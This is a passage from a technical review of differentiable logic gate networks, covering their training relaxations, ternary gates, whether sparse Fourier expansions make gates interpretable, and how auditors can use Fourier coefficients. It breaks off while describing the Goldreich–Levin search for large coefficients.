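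To make the gates smooth, the method replaces each truth value with a number p between 0 and 1, the probability that the wire is True. A gate with inputs p and q outputs the probability that its result is True, assuming the inputs are independent. This probability is pq for AND and p + q − 2pq for XOR.

These formulas are Fourier expansions on a different scale. If two independent ±1 inputs have averages x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, their product has average xy. The average output of AND is then −1/2 + x/2 + y/2 + xy/2, which is the Fourier expansion of AND with averages in place of truth values.

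To make the choice smooth, each unit has one weight Ω_i for each of the sixteen gates. The softmax function turns these weights into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of gate i = e^(Ω_i) / Σ_j e^(Ω_j).

The unit outputs the average of the sixteen gates' outputs, weighted by their shares. The gates in the last layer form one group per class, and the network's answer is the class whose group has the largest total output. Hardening keeps the gate with the largest share in each unit and discards the other fifteen. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) still describes this as the standard training method.

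A unit has sixteen weights, but the four Fourier coefficients of its blend fully determine its output. Each coefficient is the weighted average of the gates' corresponding coefficients. Rüttgers and colleagues trace two problems to this redundancy.

One problem is that gradients vanish. Every gate appears together with its negation, which responds to each input in the opposite direction, so the two largely cancel if their shares are similar. In a 40-layer network with random starting weights, the gradient shrank to about 10⁻³⁴ on its way back to the first layer. In 2024 Petersen and colleagues reduced this by starting every unit mostly as a wire that copies one input. They gave the wire a weight of 5 and the other gates a weight of 0, so the wire's share starts at 91%.

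The redundancy can also make hardening pick the wrong gate. Rüttgers and colleagues give the example of a unit with a share of 0.4 for x, 0.3 for y and 0.3 for OR. Its expansion is

0.15 + 0.55x + 0.45y − 0.15xy,

which equals 1 when both inputs are True, 0.4 when only x is, 0.2 when only y is, and −1 when neither is. The signs match OR on all four rows. But x has the largest share, so hardening turns the unit into a wire, which gives the wrong output when only y is True.

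### Four numbers per gate

Rüttgers and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, replaced the sixteen weights with four, one for each row of the truth table. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns each weight t into a probability, and the unit averages the four probabilities according to how likely each row is:

pq·σ(t_TT) + p(1 − q)·σ(t_TF) + (1 − p)q·σ(t_FT) + (1 − p)(1 − q)·σ(t_FF).

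The experiments used a sine curve instead of the sigmoid because it worked slightly better. Hardening rounds each of the four probabilities to 0 or 1, which always gives the nearest gate.

Gerlach, Våge and colleagues (2025), in *WARP-LUTs*, used four Walsh coefficients instead, Walsh being another name for the Boolean Fourier basis. The unit computes

σ((c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃xy)/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how sharply the output switches from 0 to 1. Hardening evaluates the expression inside the sigmoid on each row and takes its sign.

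The two sets of four numbers are related by a change of basis. With τ = 1, the two units agree on every row of the truth table if

t_TT = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃,
t_TF = c₀ + c₁ − c₂ − c₃,
t_FT = c₀ − c₁ + c₂ − c₃,
t_FF = c₀ − c₁ − c₂ + c₃.

This is the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which also turns Fourier coefficients into a truth table. The Walsh and truth-table forms both have 2ⁿ parameters for n inputs, although Gerlach and colleagues (2026) call the Walsh form "the most parameter-efficient representation".

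The two units give different outputs for inputs between the rows of the truth table, because the truth-table unit applies the sigmoid before averaging and the Walsh unit applies it afterwards. For example, if the truth-table weights are 4, −4, −4 and −4, which harden to AND, and both inputs have probability 1/2, the truth-table unit outputs 0.26 and the Walsh unit outputs 0.12.

If both units applied the sigmoid in the same place, plain gradient descent would train them identically, apart from the learning rate. The transform preserves angles and doubles every length, so a learning rate of η for the Walsh coefficients has the same effect as 4η for the truth-table weights. The choice of basis does affect training with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step separately, and with an L1 penalty, which depends on the axes.

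### What the smaller forms gain in training

Rüttgers and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In a network 20 times deeper than the original design, the four-weight form took 26,000 training steps to pass the best accuracy of the sixteen-weight form, which the sixteen-weight form had taken 222,000 steps to reach. In a convolutional network at five times the original depth, the four-weight form's accuracy after hardening was more than 1.3 times that of the sixteen-weight form. The two were within a few percentage points of each other before hardening, so most of the gain came from losing less accuracy during hardening.

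Using four weights does not solve the gradient problem by itself. With random starting weights, the gradient still fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ over 40 layers, and the good results also depended on starting each unit as a wire. Rüttgers and colleagues also had to switch off weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards 0. In this form a weight of 0 means a probability of 1/2, so the penalty moves probabilities away from 0 and 1 and makes hardening more damaging.

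The Walsh form brought similar savings. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Gerlach and colleagues cut a network from 20.48 million weights to 5.12 million and reached comparable accuracy. Each training step took about a third as long.

The 2026 version of WARP extended the method to gates with four and six inputs. Larger gates suit FPGAs, programmable chips whose basic components are often six-input lookup tables. When Gerlach and colleagues used fewer gates to keep the number of connections the same, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed similar, though it was slightly lower with six inputs. Larger gates can also shorten a circuit. To combine 16 inputs, the original method uses a tree of 15 two-input gates with 240 weights, while WARP can use five four-input gates with 80 weights. These larger gates were slightly more accurate but took longer to train.

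Gerlach and colleagues also compared WARP with an existing truth-table method in a deeper network. WARP trained successfully with four and six inputs, while the truth-table method failed to learn at all. But WARP also started its units as wires and applied the sigmoid in a different place, so this result doesn't show that the Walsh basis is better. Gerlach and colleagues credit the starting weights for WARP's advantage with two inputs.

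Both methods still lose some accuracy when the gates are hardened. In WARP, this drop grew during training, especially for larger gates. Adding random noise inside the sigmoid reduced it, because the network then had to work with outputs close to 0 and 1. Using hard gates to compute the output and smooth ones only for the gradient removes the drop, but makes the gradient approximate. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) instead hardens the gates gradually during training, using the predicted effect on the task to decide when to harden each one.

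The four trained weights in WARP are not the Fourier coefficients of the final gate. For example, the weights −0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.1 give 1.3, −0.9, −1.1 and −2.9 on the four rows. These signs match AND, so the unit hardens to AND, whose coefficient on xy is 1/2. The trained weight on xy is only 0.1, which understates how much x and y interact in the final gate. To get the gate's coefficients, one has to harden the unit first and then transform its truth table.

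### Nine coefficients for a ternary gate

A softmax over gates is impractical in three-valued logic because each unit would need 19,683 weights. Damera and colleagues use nine weights per unit, which are the coefficients of 1, x, y, xy, x², y², x²y, xy² and x²y² in a polynomial. The unit evaluates this polynomial and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. To harden the unit, they evaluate the polynomial on the nine rows of the truth table and round each value to −1, 0 or 1.

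During training, a "commitment" penalty pushes each gate's nine values towards the three truth values. Its weight starts near 0 and rises, so the gates can change freely at first and settle later. Damera and colleagues prove that the penalty equals the average squared error from rounding, which follows from its definition. The result applies to each gate separately, on inputs that are exact truth values. It puts no limit on the whole network's loss of accuracy, because a rounding error in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

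The CIFAR-10 results show how large that loss can be. The binary networks in the table use the original sixteen weights per gate.

| Units | Binary accuracy, before → after hardening | Ternary accuracy, before → after hardening | Ternary gap (points) | Rounding error | Output units at Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48K | 49.3% → 48.9% | 45.4% → 42.6% | 2.8 | 0.298 | 5.9% |
| 60K (five layers) | 49.3% → 49.4% | 45.0% → 43.0% | 2.0 | 0.218 | 7.3% |
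| 96K | 50.7% → 51.4% | 50.3% → 36.1% | 14.1 | 0.253 | 6.2% |
| 144K | 51.4% → 51.7% | 51.5% → 38.5% | 13.0 | 0.074 | 6.0% |
| 192K | 51.6% → 52.0% | 51.2% → 39.2% | 11.9 | 0.067 | 9.3% |
| 512K | 52.5% → 53.0% | 52.1% → 48.4% | 3.7 | 0.029 | 24.6% |

Before hardening, the binary and ternary networks are about equally accurate at 96K units and above. After hardening, the binary networks are more accurate at every size, because their accuracy changes by less than a point. The accuracy that ternary networks lose in hardening rises to 14.1 points at 96K units and falls to 3.7 at 512K. This loss doesn't simply follow the rounding error. It is almost the same at 96K and 144K units, though the rounding error is more than three times as large at 96K.

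Damera and colleagues suggest that the smallest networks have little accuracy to lose from hardening. Another possible reason is the learning rate, which was 0.003 for the 48K and 60K networks and 0.001 for the others, so the jump at 96K may have little to do with size. The later fall is better evidence that size has an effect, since the 144K and 512K networks had the same learning rate and number of steps. The accuracies after hardening come from 2,000 test images, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the small differences between the 96K, 144K and 192K networks could be chance.

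The ternary networks also trained 1.5 to 3.1 times faster than the binary ones. Much of that speedup could come from having nine weights instead of sixteen, and the paper includes no comparison with the four-weight binary forms.

The main attraction of ternary gates is that a circuit can output Unknown when the evidence is unclear. On a synthetic task with two crescent-shaped classes, the ternary circuit was 98.1% accurate on the half of the samples where it separated the classes most clearly. Damera and colleagues compare this with 91.8% for the binary circuit, which was scored on all the samples. When they selected the clearest half for both kinds of circuit on CIFAR-10, the binary circuit was more accurate, at 70.3% versus 61.5% with 512K units.

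### The proposed L1 penalty

Damera and colleagues propose a second penalty, the average L1 norm of the gates. With N units, the training objective would be

task loss + λ · commitment penalty + β · (1/N) Σ_j ‖f̂_j‖₁,

where ‖f̂_j‖₁ is the L1 norm of unit j. The commitment penalty accepts any of the 19,683 gates, and the L1 penalty is supposed to favour sparse, interpretable ones. The paper gives no value for β and no results with and without the penalty, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

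The L1 penalty also might not work as intended. The gate that always outputs Unknown is 0 on every row, so all nine of its coefficients are 0 and its L1 norm is 0, whereas a Boolean gate's L1 norm is at least 1. A ternary gate has less energy the more often it outputs Unknown, so the L1 penalty can fall just because gates give fewer known outputs. The commitment penalty is also 0 for a gate that always outputs Unknown, so only the task loss discourages a network made entirely of such gates.

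The penalty shrinks coefficients gradually, which also affects ternary gates differently from binary ones. Multiplying all of a binary gate's coefficients by 0.4 leaves the sign of every output the same, so the gate hardens to the same function. The same scaling puts all of a ternary gate's outputs between −0.4 and 0.4, and hardening rounds them to Unknown. The commitment penalty counteracts this shrinkage while the outputs are still closer to ±1 than to 0, but its weight is small early in training.

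In the paper's unnormalised basis, every ternary gate except constant Unknown has a norm of at least 1. Exactly eight gates have a norm of 1: constant True, constant False, x, y, their negations, XOR and XNOR. Kleene AND and OR have norms well above 1. The penalty therefore favours constants and wires, which are easy to read, but it also favours XOR over AND.

Some pressure towards Unknown could be useful, because an output unit that is always Unknown adds nothing to its class total and can be deleted. Damera and colleagues interpret the 24.6% of Unknown outputs in their largest network as this kind of pruning. The training objective they describe for those experiments does not include the L1 penalty. To reward sparsity without rewarding Unknown, one could divide the L1 norm of the normalised coefficients by the square root of their total energy. This ratio is 1 for any gate with a single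 term, and scaling all the coefficients by the same factor doesn't change it.

### How much of the energy profile comes from the starting weights

Damera and colleagues also report how the energy of the learned gates is divided among terms of different degree (the sum of a term's exponents). They suggest using this profile to judge whether a network really uses three-valued logic. The table compares the profile with two baselines, calculated for this report from the basis and from the paper's starting weights.

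| | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gates | 11.1% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Starting weights, before rounding | 38% | 35% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Starting weights, rounded to gates | 36% | 32% | 22% | 8% | 3% |
| Trained, 48K units | 18.1% | 36.8% | 31.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% |
| Trained, 144K units | 17.0% | 32.6% | 33.5% | 13.4% | 3.5% |

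A random gate spreads its energy evenly, on average, over the nine normalised basis functions: one of degree 0, two of degree 1, three of degree 2, two of degree 3 and one of degree 4. The trained gates have much less energy than this at degrees 3 and 4, which could suggest that training favours simple gates.

The starting weights suggest that training isn't needed to explain the low energy at high degrees. Damera and colleagues draw the nine polynomial coefficients independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.45. This already favours low degrees, partly because x² averages 2/3 and so adds to the constant term. Rounding the untrained polynomials gives gates with about 8% of their energy at degree 3 and 3% at degree 4, both lower than in the trained 144K network. The larger change is at degree 0, where the share falls from about 36% before training to 17.0% after, and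 most of the difference goes to degree 2.

This comparison assumes that the paper's figures count each gate as often as it occurs. The paper describes the profile as covering the distinct gates in each network, but the figures cannot be averages that count each distinct gate once. The 144K network contains 14,375 of the 19,683 possible gates, and at an average of 17.0%, their degree-0 shares would add up to about 2,444, more than the total of 2,187 for all possible gates. Adding up the gates' energies before taking percentages also leads to a contradiction. The assumption may be right, or the paper may have scaled the coefficients differently.

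Even a correct profile by degree would not show whether a network uses three-valued logic, because degree 2 combines the xy term, which Boolean gates also use, with the x² and y² terms, which they do not need. A more informative test would separate these terms and compare the same network before and after training.

### Weights inside a sign function

Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, takes a different approach to Boolean functions. The method represents each function as

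f(x) = sign(Σ_S w_S χ_S(x)), with every w_S equal to −1, 0 or 1.

Pavlov calls the list of weights a ternary mask, although the functions are two-valued. The parity functions χ_S stay fixed, and the method selects which ones to use and with what sign. A circuit can then evaluate the function by adding and subtracting, without multiplying by fractions.

For two inputs, gradient descent finds the masks. Each weight starts as a probability distribution over −1, 0 and 1, and lowering the temperature concentrates the distribution on one value. Pavlov trained XOR, AND, OR and implication one after another, and all four reached 100% accuracy. XOR has the sparsest mask, with a single term, but it took about 3,000 steps to train, while AND and OR took fewer than 500. A second stage selects one of these four gates for each output and can flip its sign, which adds NAND, NOR, XNOR and the negation of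 implication. This stage made no errors in ten runs with different random seeds.

Gradient descent worked less well for larger functions, averaging 76% accuracy on ten functions of three inputs. Pavlov therefore checked all 6,561 possible masks and found a correct one for each of the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs.

For ten functions of four inputs, Pavlov computed the exact Fourier coefficients from the truth table and rounded them to −1, 0 or 1. A random search then corrected any remaining errors, giving a correct mask for all ten functions. A separate enumeration found masks for all 65,536 functions of four inputs. These results show that the masks exist, but finding them required the complete truth table, which a network learning from examples does not have. With five inputs, a heuristic search found masks for only 397 of 500 random functions, and nobody knows whether the rest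 have one.

Pavlov states that the weights are not Fourier coefficients, but still describes the method as explainable in the paper's conclusion because each Fourier coefficient measures a function's correlation with a parity function. The weights in a mask do not measure this correlation. For example, Pavlov's mask for majority of three gives one input a weight of 0, even though majority has a Fourier coefficient of 1/2 on every input.

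A function can also have several masks. With True as +1, the learned mask for AND is sign(−1 + x + y + xy), whose weights are exactly twice the Fourier coefficients. The sum inside is 2 when both inputs are True and −2 otherwise, so removing any one term leaves the sign unchanged. Removing xy gives sign(−1 + x + y), and removing y gives sign(−1 + x + xy), and both still compute AND. A reader who took a zero weight to mean missing dependence would wrongly conclude from the first that x and y don't interact, and from the second that y has no effect of its own.

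The same argument applies to any mask that has an even number of terms and never gives a sum of 0. Every sum is at least 2 in absolute value, so a term can always be dropped. The smallest mask that never gives 0 therefore has an odd number of terms, whereas every AND-type gate of two inputs has four Fourier coefficients. *The Banach-Butterfly Invariant* (Pavlov, 2026) computed the smallest mask for each function of four inputs and found an average of 6.42 terms and a maximum of 9. The earlier search had used all 16 terms for the AND of four inputs, so the number of terms in a mask can depend as much on the search as on the function.

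## Whether a sparse spectrum makes a gate easier to read

Damera and colleagues justify their L1 penalty by saying that gates with few nonzero coefficients are interpretable. Pavlov claims more broadly that a network that selects Fourier coefficients is "intrinsically explainable", and adds that weights of −1, 0 and 1 are easy for people to read.

Neither paper tests its claim on people. The closest to such a test is an experiment in which Pavlov estimated the coefficients of a 16-input majority function from samples. The best method that did not use the function's symmetry reached 72% accuracy, and one that forced terms with the same number of inputs to have equal coefficients reached 86%. Pavlov concludes that using the symmetry made the result more explainable as well as more accurate, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

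The claim depends on three premises:

1. A gate with few nonzero coefficients has a short description.
2. A gate with a short description in this basis is easy for people to understand.
3. A circuit is easy to understand if its gates are.

### Which functions each format favours

The first premise is true if the description is the Fourier expansion itself, since an expansion with one term is shorter than one with 64. But logic has other standard formats, and a function can be short in one and long in another.

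One alternative is the algebraic normal form, an XOR of ANDs without negations. For example, x OR y becomes x XOR y XOR (x AND y). Another is the DNF formula, an OR of ANDs. A decision diagram is a decision tree that reads the inputs in a fixed order and merges identical subtrees. Its size is the number of nodes that read an input.

The table compares four functions of six inputs. A single input counts as an AND of one.

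| Function of six inputs | Fourier terms | ANDs in the algebraic normal form | ANDs in the shortest DNF formula | Nodes in the decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 6 | 32 | 11 |
| AND | 64 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| OR | 64 | 63 | 6 | 6 |
| Multiplexer (2 address, 4 data) | 16 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

XOR is shortest as a Fourier expansion and longest as a DNF formula, while AND is the reverse. The algebraic normal form has one term for AND but 63 for OR, whereas the Fourier expansions of AND and OR are equally long. Size can also depend on the order of the inputs within a single format. The decision diagram for the multiplexer has seven nodes if the address is tested first, but 29 if the four data inputs are tested first.

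No format can give most functions short descriptions. There are 2^64 Boolean functions of six inputs but fewer than 2^40 descriptions shorter than 40 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million can have a description that short. The choice of format therefore determines which few functions look simple.

A function that is True on only a few rows looks complicated in the Fourier basis. Pavlov cites the uncertainty principle behind this, under which the number of rows where a function is nonzero, multiplied by the number of nonzero coefficients, is at least 2^n. For a gate that is True on t rows, with outputs coded as 1 for True and 0 for False, each coefficient is at most t/2^n in absolute value and the energies add up to t/2^n, so at least 2^n/t coefficients are nonzero. Returning to ±1 outputs can remove only the constant term. A function of ten inputs that is True on two rows therefore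 has at least 511 nonzero coefficients, although listing those two rows is enough to describe it.

The same thing happens with ternary gates. Kleene AND has a very short description, the smaller of its two inputs, but its expansion in the real basis uses seven of the nine terms.

### What people find hard to learn

Psychologists have measured how hard people find many of these functions to learn. In the best-known experiment, which Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins published in 1961, participants learned to sort eight objects into two classes of four. The objects differed in three two-valued features, such as size, shape and shading, so each way of sorting them is a Boolean function of three inputs. These functions fall into six types if we ignore which feature plays which role and which value of a feature counts as True.

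Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. The table lists this order alongside the Fourier measures.

| Type | Rule, apart from negations | Difficulty | Sparsity | L1 norm | Degree | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One input | Easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | XOR of two inputs | Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
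| III | One input selects between the other two | Middle | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| IV | Majority | Middle | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| V | XOR of one input with the AND of the other two | Middle | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| VI | XOR of all three inputs | Hardest | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Type VI is as simple as type I when measured by sparsity or the L1 norm, but it is the type with the least structure for people to exploit. *Learning Type I and Type II regularities* describes it as requiring people to memorise every object and its class.

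Total influence correctly ranks type I as the simplest and type VI as the most complex, but it ranks type II as more complex than III and IV. Degree never ranks a harder type below an easier one, though it produces several ties. Counting the inputs that matter gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3 for types I to VI, which does at least as well and needs no Fourier analysis. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* reports that the initial difficulty of the six problems closely follows the number of features a learner has to consider.

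Type VI has also ranked low in later work. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes an online version in which 200 people were each given one of four types to learn. They saw one object at a time, chose a class and found out whether they were right. To pass, they had to complete two blocks of trials in a row without a mistake. Everyone passed on type I, compared with 73% on type II, 56% on type IV and 45% on type VI.

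The rank of type II is less certain. In the same online experiment, the learning curves for types II and IV were similar, though more people eventually mastered type II. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, found that type II lost its advantage over type IV when the objects were harder to analyse into separate features. Later work by Kurtz and others suggests that the advantage depends on how strongly the instructions emphasise verbal rules. According to *Pigeon category learning* (2019), people do better on type II than its structure alone would predict, which researchers take as a sign that people are using a rule. These findings weaken the case against total influence, which ranks type II as more complex than type IV, but not the case against the L1 norm, which fails mainly on type VI.

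### Formula length as a measure of difficulty

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a concept's difficulty is proportional to the length of the shortest AND, OR and NOT formula for it. Length is the total number of times inputs appear in the formula, negated or not. The lengths Feldman gives for types I to VI are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the observed order of difficulty exactly.

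The match is looser than it looks, because Feldman used approximate methods to shorten the formulas and two of them can be shorter still. Feldman's example of type III is equivalent to

(NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c),

which has length 4, the same as type II. Majority has a formula of length 5, (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b)). The corrected lengths are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. They still make type VI by far the hardest, but they no longer explain why people find type II easier than type III.

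Feldman also tested a much wider range of concepts, covering 41 types with three or four features. Participants saw drawings of "amoebas", with the members of a species in the upper half of the screen and the non-members below. They had five seconds for each object in the smaller group, then classified every object from memory. Accuracy generally fell as the formulas got longer.

Among these concepts, those with three features and three objects in the smaller class fall into three types, with formula lengths of 3, 5 and 8. All three types have one coefficient of ±3/4 and seven of ±1/4, which gives each a sparsity of 8 and an L1 norm of 2.5, so no measure that depends only on the sizes of the coefficients can distinguish them. Their total influences are 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, in the same order as the formula lengths.

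Participants also did better when the smaller class was labelled as the species. Swapping the labels negates the function, so measures that ignore signs cannot reflect this difference. Formula length and labelling together explained only about half of the variation in accuracy.

In experiments on two-input functions, too, the function with the lowest L1 norm was among the hardest to learn. *On the learning difficulty of visual and auditory modal concepts* (Vigo, Doan and colleagues, 2017) reviews several of these experiments. Bourne found in 1970 that AND was the easiest to learn, followed by OR, "if x then y", and XNOR. Reznick and colleagues found in 1978 that AND and OR were easier than the other two, with no clear order within each pair. The L1 norm is 1 for XNOR and 2 for the other three functions.

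Feldman's results support the idea that people find a function easier if it has a short description, but the predicted order of difficulty depends on which operations the description can use. If formulas could also use XOR, the formula for type VI would shrink from length 10 to length 3, while the one for type III would stay at 4. The predicted order would then be wrong in the same way as with the L1 norm. Fourier expansions have this problem because an XOR of any number of inputs counts as a single term.

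However, learning a rule from examples is a different task from reading one. Someone who already knows that type VI means "True when an odd number of inputs are True" can apply it without memorising anything. The online experiments also excluded people who used pen and paper, which an engineer checking a circuit would have. The results are therefore strong evidence against sparsity as a measure of how easily people learn a function from its behaviour, but weaker evidence against sparse expansions as an aid to reading one.

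A direct test would show people the same gates written as Fourier expansions, formulas and truth tables, and compare how quickly and accurately they predict outputs or notice an altered gate. The format may make little difference for two-input Boolean gates, because there are only 16 and a reader can learn their names. It could matter more for two-input ternary gates, because there are 19,683 and nearly all of them have no name.

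### How many gates there are to read

Damera and colleagues count the distinct gates in their trained networks. The binary networks use all 16 possible gates at every size. The ternary networks use thousands:

| Units | Distinct ternary gates | Copies of the most common gate | Gates that appear only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48K | 8,987 | 224 | 3,149 |
| 96K | 12,655 | 144 | 3,032 |
| 144K | 14,375 | 190 | 2,578 |
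| 192K | 14,360 | 338 | 2,181 |
| 512K | 13,955 | 1,490 | 1,710 |

Reading the 13,955 distinct gates in the largest network would take about 233 hours at one minute per gate, not counting the time to examine the connections. Networks trained on small problems can also use many distinct gates. On the task with two crescent-shaped classes, a ternary network with 1,736 units used 1,214 distinct gates to classify points described by only two numbers.

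Damera and colleagues point out that the most common gates lie close to 15 familiar ones, such as AND, OR and XOR, on a map that places gates with similar truth tables near each other. The familiar gates themselves make up at most 4.4% of the largest network, or 22,350 units, even if each is as frequent as the most common gate. A gate near a familiar one can also differ from it in an important way. Eighteen ternary gates differ from Kleene AND in exactly one of its nine outputs, and one of them outputs False when both inputs are True.

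Having fewer kinds of gate does not make a circuit readable either. One can rebuild any Boolean circuit from NAND gates alone, so a reader would have only one gate to learn, but the rebuilt circuit would usually be larger and no easier to follow. The binary network with 512,000 units has only 16 kinds of gate, all familiar, and is hard to read because of how they combine.

### How terms multiply when gates combine

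In the ±1 coding, combining gates means substituting one polynomial into another. As Damera and colleagues note, the expansion of AND still holds when Boolean functions p and q take the place of its inputs:

p AND q = −1/2 + p/2 + q/2 + pq/2.

Take the circuit (w OR x) AND (y OR z), which has three gates with four terms each. If u stands for w + x − wx and v for y + z − yz, the two ORs are (1 + u)/2 and (1 + v)/2. Substituting them into the rule gives

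1/8 + 3u/8 + 3v/8 + uv/8.

Since u and v have three terms each and their product has nine, the full expansion has all 16 possible terms in four inputs.

Any tree of ANDs and ORs that uses each input once also has no zero coefficients. A single input is True on one row of its truth table and False on the other. Combining two branches with AND multiplies their numbers of True rows, and combining them with OR multiplies their numbers of False rows, so the number of True rows stays odd. By the same counting argument as for two-input gates, a function of two or more inputs that is True on an odd number of rows has no zero coefficients. A four-layer tree with 16 inputs has 15 two-input gates. Those gates have 60 terms in total, but the function they compute has 65,536.

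Using sparser gates does not necessarily prevent this growth in the number of terms. XOR has only one term, but the XOR of two functions is minus their product. If two ANDs with separate inputs feed an XOR, each AND has four terms and the result has 16.

A network whose gates all have only one term stays sparse but can compute very little. The only one-term Boolean gates are constants, wires, negated wires, XOR and XNOR. Multiplying products together gives another product, so every output of the network is a constant, a parity function or the negation of one. To compute anything else, the network needs some gates with four terms.

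Terms can also cancel when gates share inputs. The circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) contains an OR and two ANDs, each with four terms, but it computes XOR, which has only one. The sparsity of individual gates is therefore a poor guide to the sparsity of the whole circuit, which can be greater or less.

Most of the networks that Damera and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 have four layers, so each output unit in these networks depends on at most 16 encoded inputs. The unit's Fourier expansion has up to 65,536 terms in a binary network and up to 3^16, or about 43 million, in a ternary one. In the largest network, the score for each class is the sum of the outputs of 12,800 such units.

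A circuit can still be easy to understand when its expansion is enormous. Pavlov builds a 64-bit adder by chaining copies of two three-input functions. At each position, the parity function gives the digit of the sum, and majority gives the carry to the next position. Writing a and b for the two digits at a position and c for the incoming carry, the outgoing carry is

(a + b + c − abc)/2.

If the incoming carry c has T terms, the outgoing carry has 2T + 2, because c appears both alone and multiplied by ab. The number of terms therefore roughly doubles at each position, starting from four for the first carry, which is an AND. The last digit of the sum has about 2.8 × 10^19 terms, but its L1 norm is only 64, because the norm of the carry rises by exactly 1 at each position.

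People can follow this adder because it repeats one step and the wires between the steps carry something they already understand. A typical logic gate network has neither advantage, since its wiring is random and nothing in its design gives the wires a recognisable meaning.

### A fixed meaning and a different penalty

The best argument for the Fourier expansion is that a given coefficient means the same thing in any network and at any position, while a weight in an ordinary neural network has no fixed meaning on its own. For a ternary gate with no name, the expansion also separates the average output, the effect of each input alone and the effects of inputs in combination.

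The Fourier coefficients are a useful summary of a gate, but a small gate's truth table is already easy to read. The table has four entries for a two-input Boolean gate and nine for a two-input ternary gate. Each entry gives the output for one pair of inputs, and reading it requires no algebra. An expansion with seven fractional coefficients is hardly easier to read than a three-by-three table. The Fourier summary becomes more valuable as the number of inputs grows and the table becomes too long to inspect.

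Another reply is to keep the expansion but change the penalty. Total influence would penalise XOR more than AND, and it ranks type VI as the hardest of the six types. One could also modify the L1 norm by multiplying each coefficient's absolute value by the square of the number of inputs in its term:

Σ_S |S|² · |f̂(S)|.

The modified norm gives 1, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 9 for types I to VI, so no harder type scores below an easier one. For Feldman's three types with three objects in the smaller class, it gives 6.5, 8 and 10.5, in the same order as their formula lengths. Among two-input gates, it gives 0 for a constant, 1 for a wire, 3 for AND and 4 for XOR. The results are encouraging for such a simple change, but many other formulas would fit so few cases. The modified norm still cannot distinguish AND from OR, because it ignores signs.

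It does not carry over neatly to ternary gates. With the normalised real basis, Kleene AND scores 2.75 and XNOR scores 2.67, so AND again looks slightly more complex. Total influence is a better candidate because it is lower for AND than for XNOR in every Fourier basis.

Favouring low degree also works badly when the task involves a parity of many inputs. Pavlov tested several methods on a parity function whose only term multiplies four of the 16 inputs, while limiting the search to terms with at most three inputs. Accuracy was between 48% and 49%, no better than guessing.

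Penalising individual gates would also fail to stop the degree from growing as gates are composed. No two-input Boolean gate has degree above 2, but the four-layer tree of ANDs and ORs has degree 16. One could instead penalise the total influence of the whole circuit, estimated by flipping single inputs at random and counting how often the output changes. This would favour circuits that a low-degree polynomial approximates well on random inputs, whatever gates they contain.

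## What an audit can establish from Fourier coefficients

An auditor may only need to know whether two circuits always agree, how often a decision depends on a protected attribute such as age, or whether any input can trigger a dangerous output, rather than how each gate works. How much Fourier coefficients help depends on the size of the circuit and the auditor's access to it. The auditor can compute every coefficient of a small circuit exactly, but a large circuit has too many, so the auditor has to estimate the important ones. If a company keeps its model secret, the auditor can only submit inputs and record the outputs.

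### Exact coefficients for small circuits

Pavlov ran the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform on functions of up to 28 inputs. A consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory computed all 268 million coefficients of a 28-input function in 0.19 seconds. The coefficients took up 1.07 GB, and each extra input doubles this, so the same card would run out of memory at 31 inputs.

Because a function has only one Fourier expansion, equal coefficients prove that two circuits agree on every input. But comparing their truth tables also proves this, and computing the transform requires those tables anyway. The transform is more useful for finding the influence of every input and the strength of every interaction at once.

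An auditor can also compute exact coefficients for parts of much larger networks. In the four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, each output unit depends on at most 16 inputs, so its truth table is small enough to transform exactly. Adding the coefficients of a class's output units gives the exact expansion of its score, even when the score depends on thousands of inputs. The auditor cannot compute the exact expansion of the network's final choice, the class with the highest score, because its coefficients are not sums of known ones.

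### Searching for the large coefficients

A coefficient is an average, so an auditor can estimate it from random inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 106,000 random inputs are enough to estimate one coefficient to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many variables the function has. But a function of 40 variables has about 1.1 trillion coefficients, and the auditor does not know in advance which ones are large.

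Goldreich and Levin published a way to search for large Fourier coefficients in 1989, and Kushilevitz and Mansour applied it to learning in 1993. The search divides the sets of inputs into groups, called buckets in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024). It starts with one bucket that contains every set and has an energy of 1, by Parseval's identity. It splits this bucket into the sets that leave out the first input and the sets that include it, then estimates the energy of each half. A coefficient of size θ has energy θ², so a bucket with less energy than θ² cannot contain one that large, and the search drops it. The search then splits the remaining buckets on the second input, and continues until it has split on every input and each surviving bucket holds a single set.

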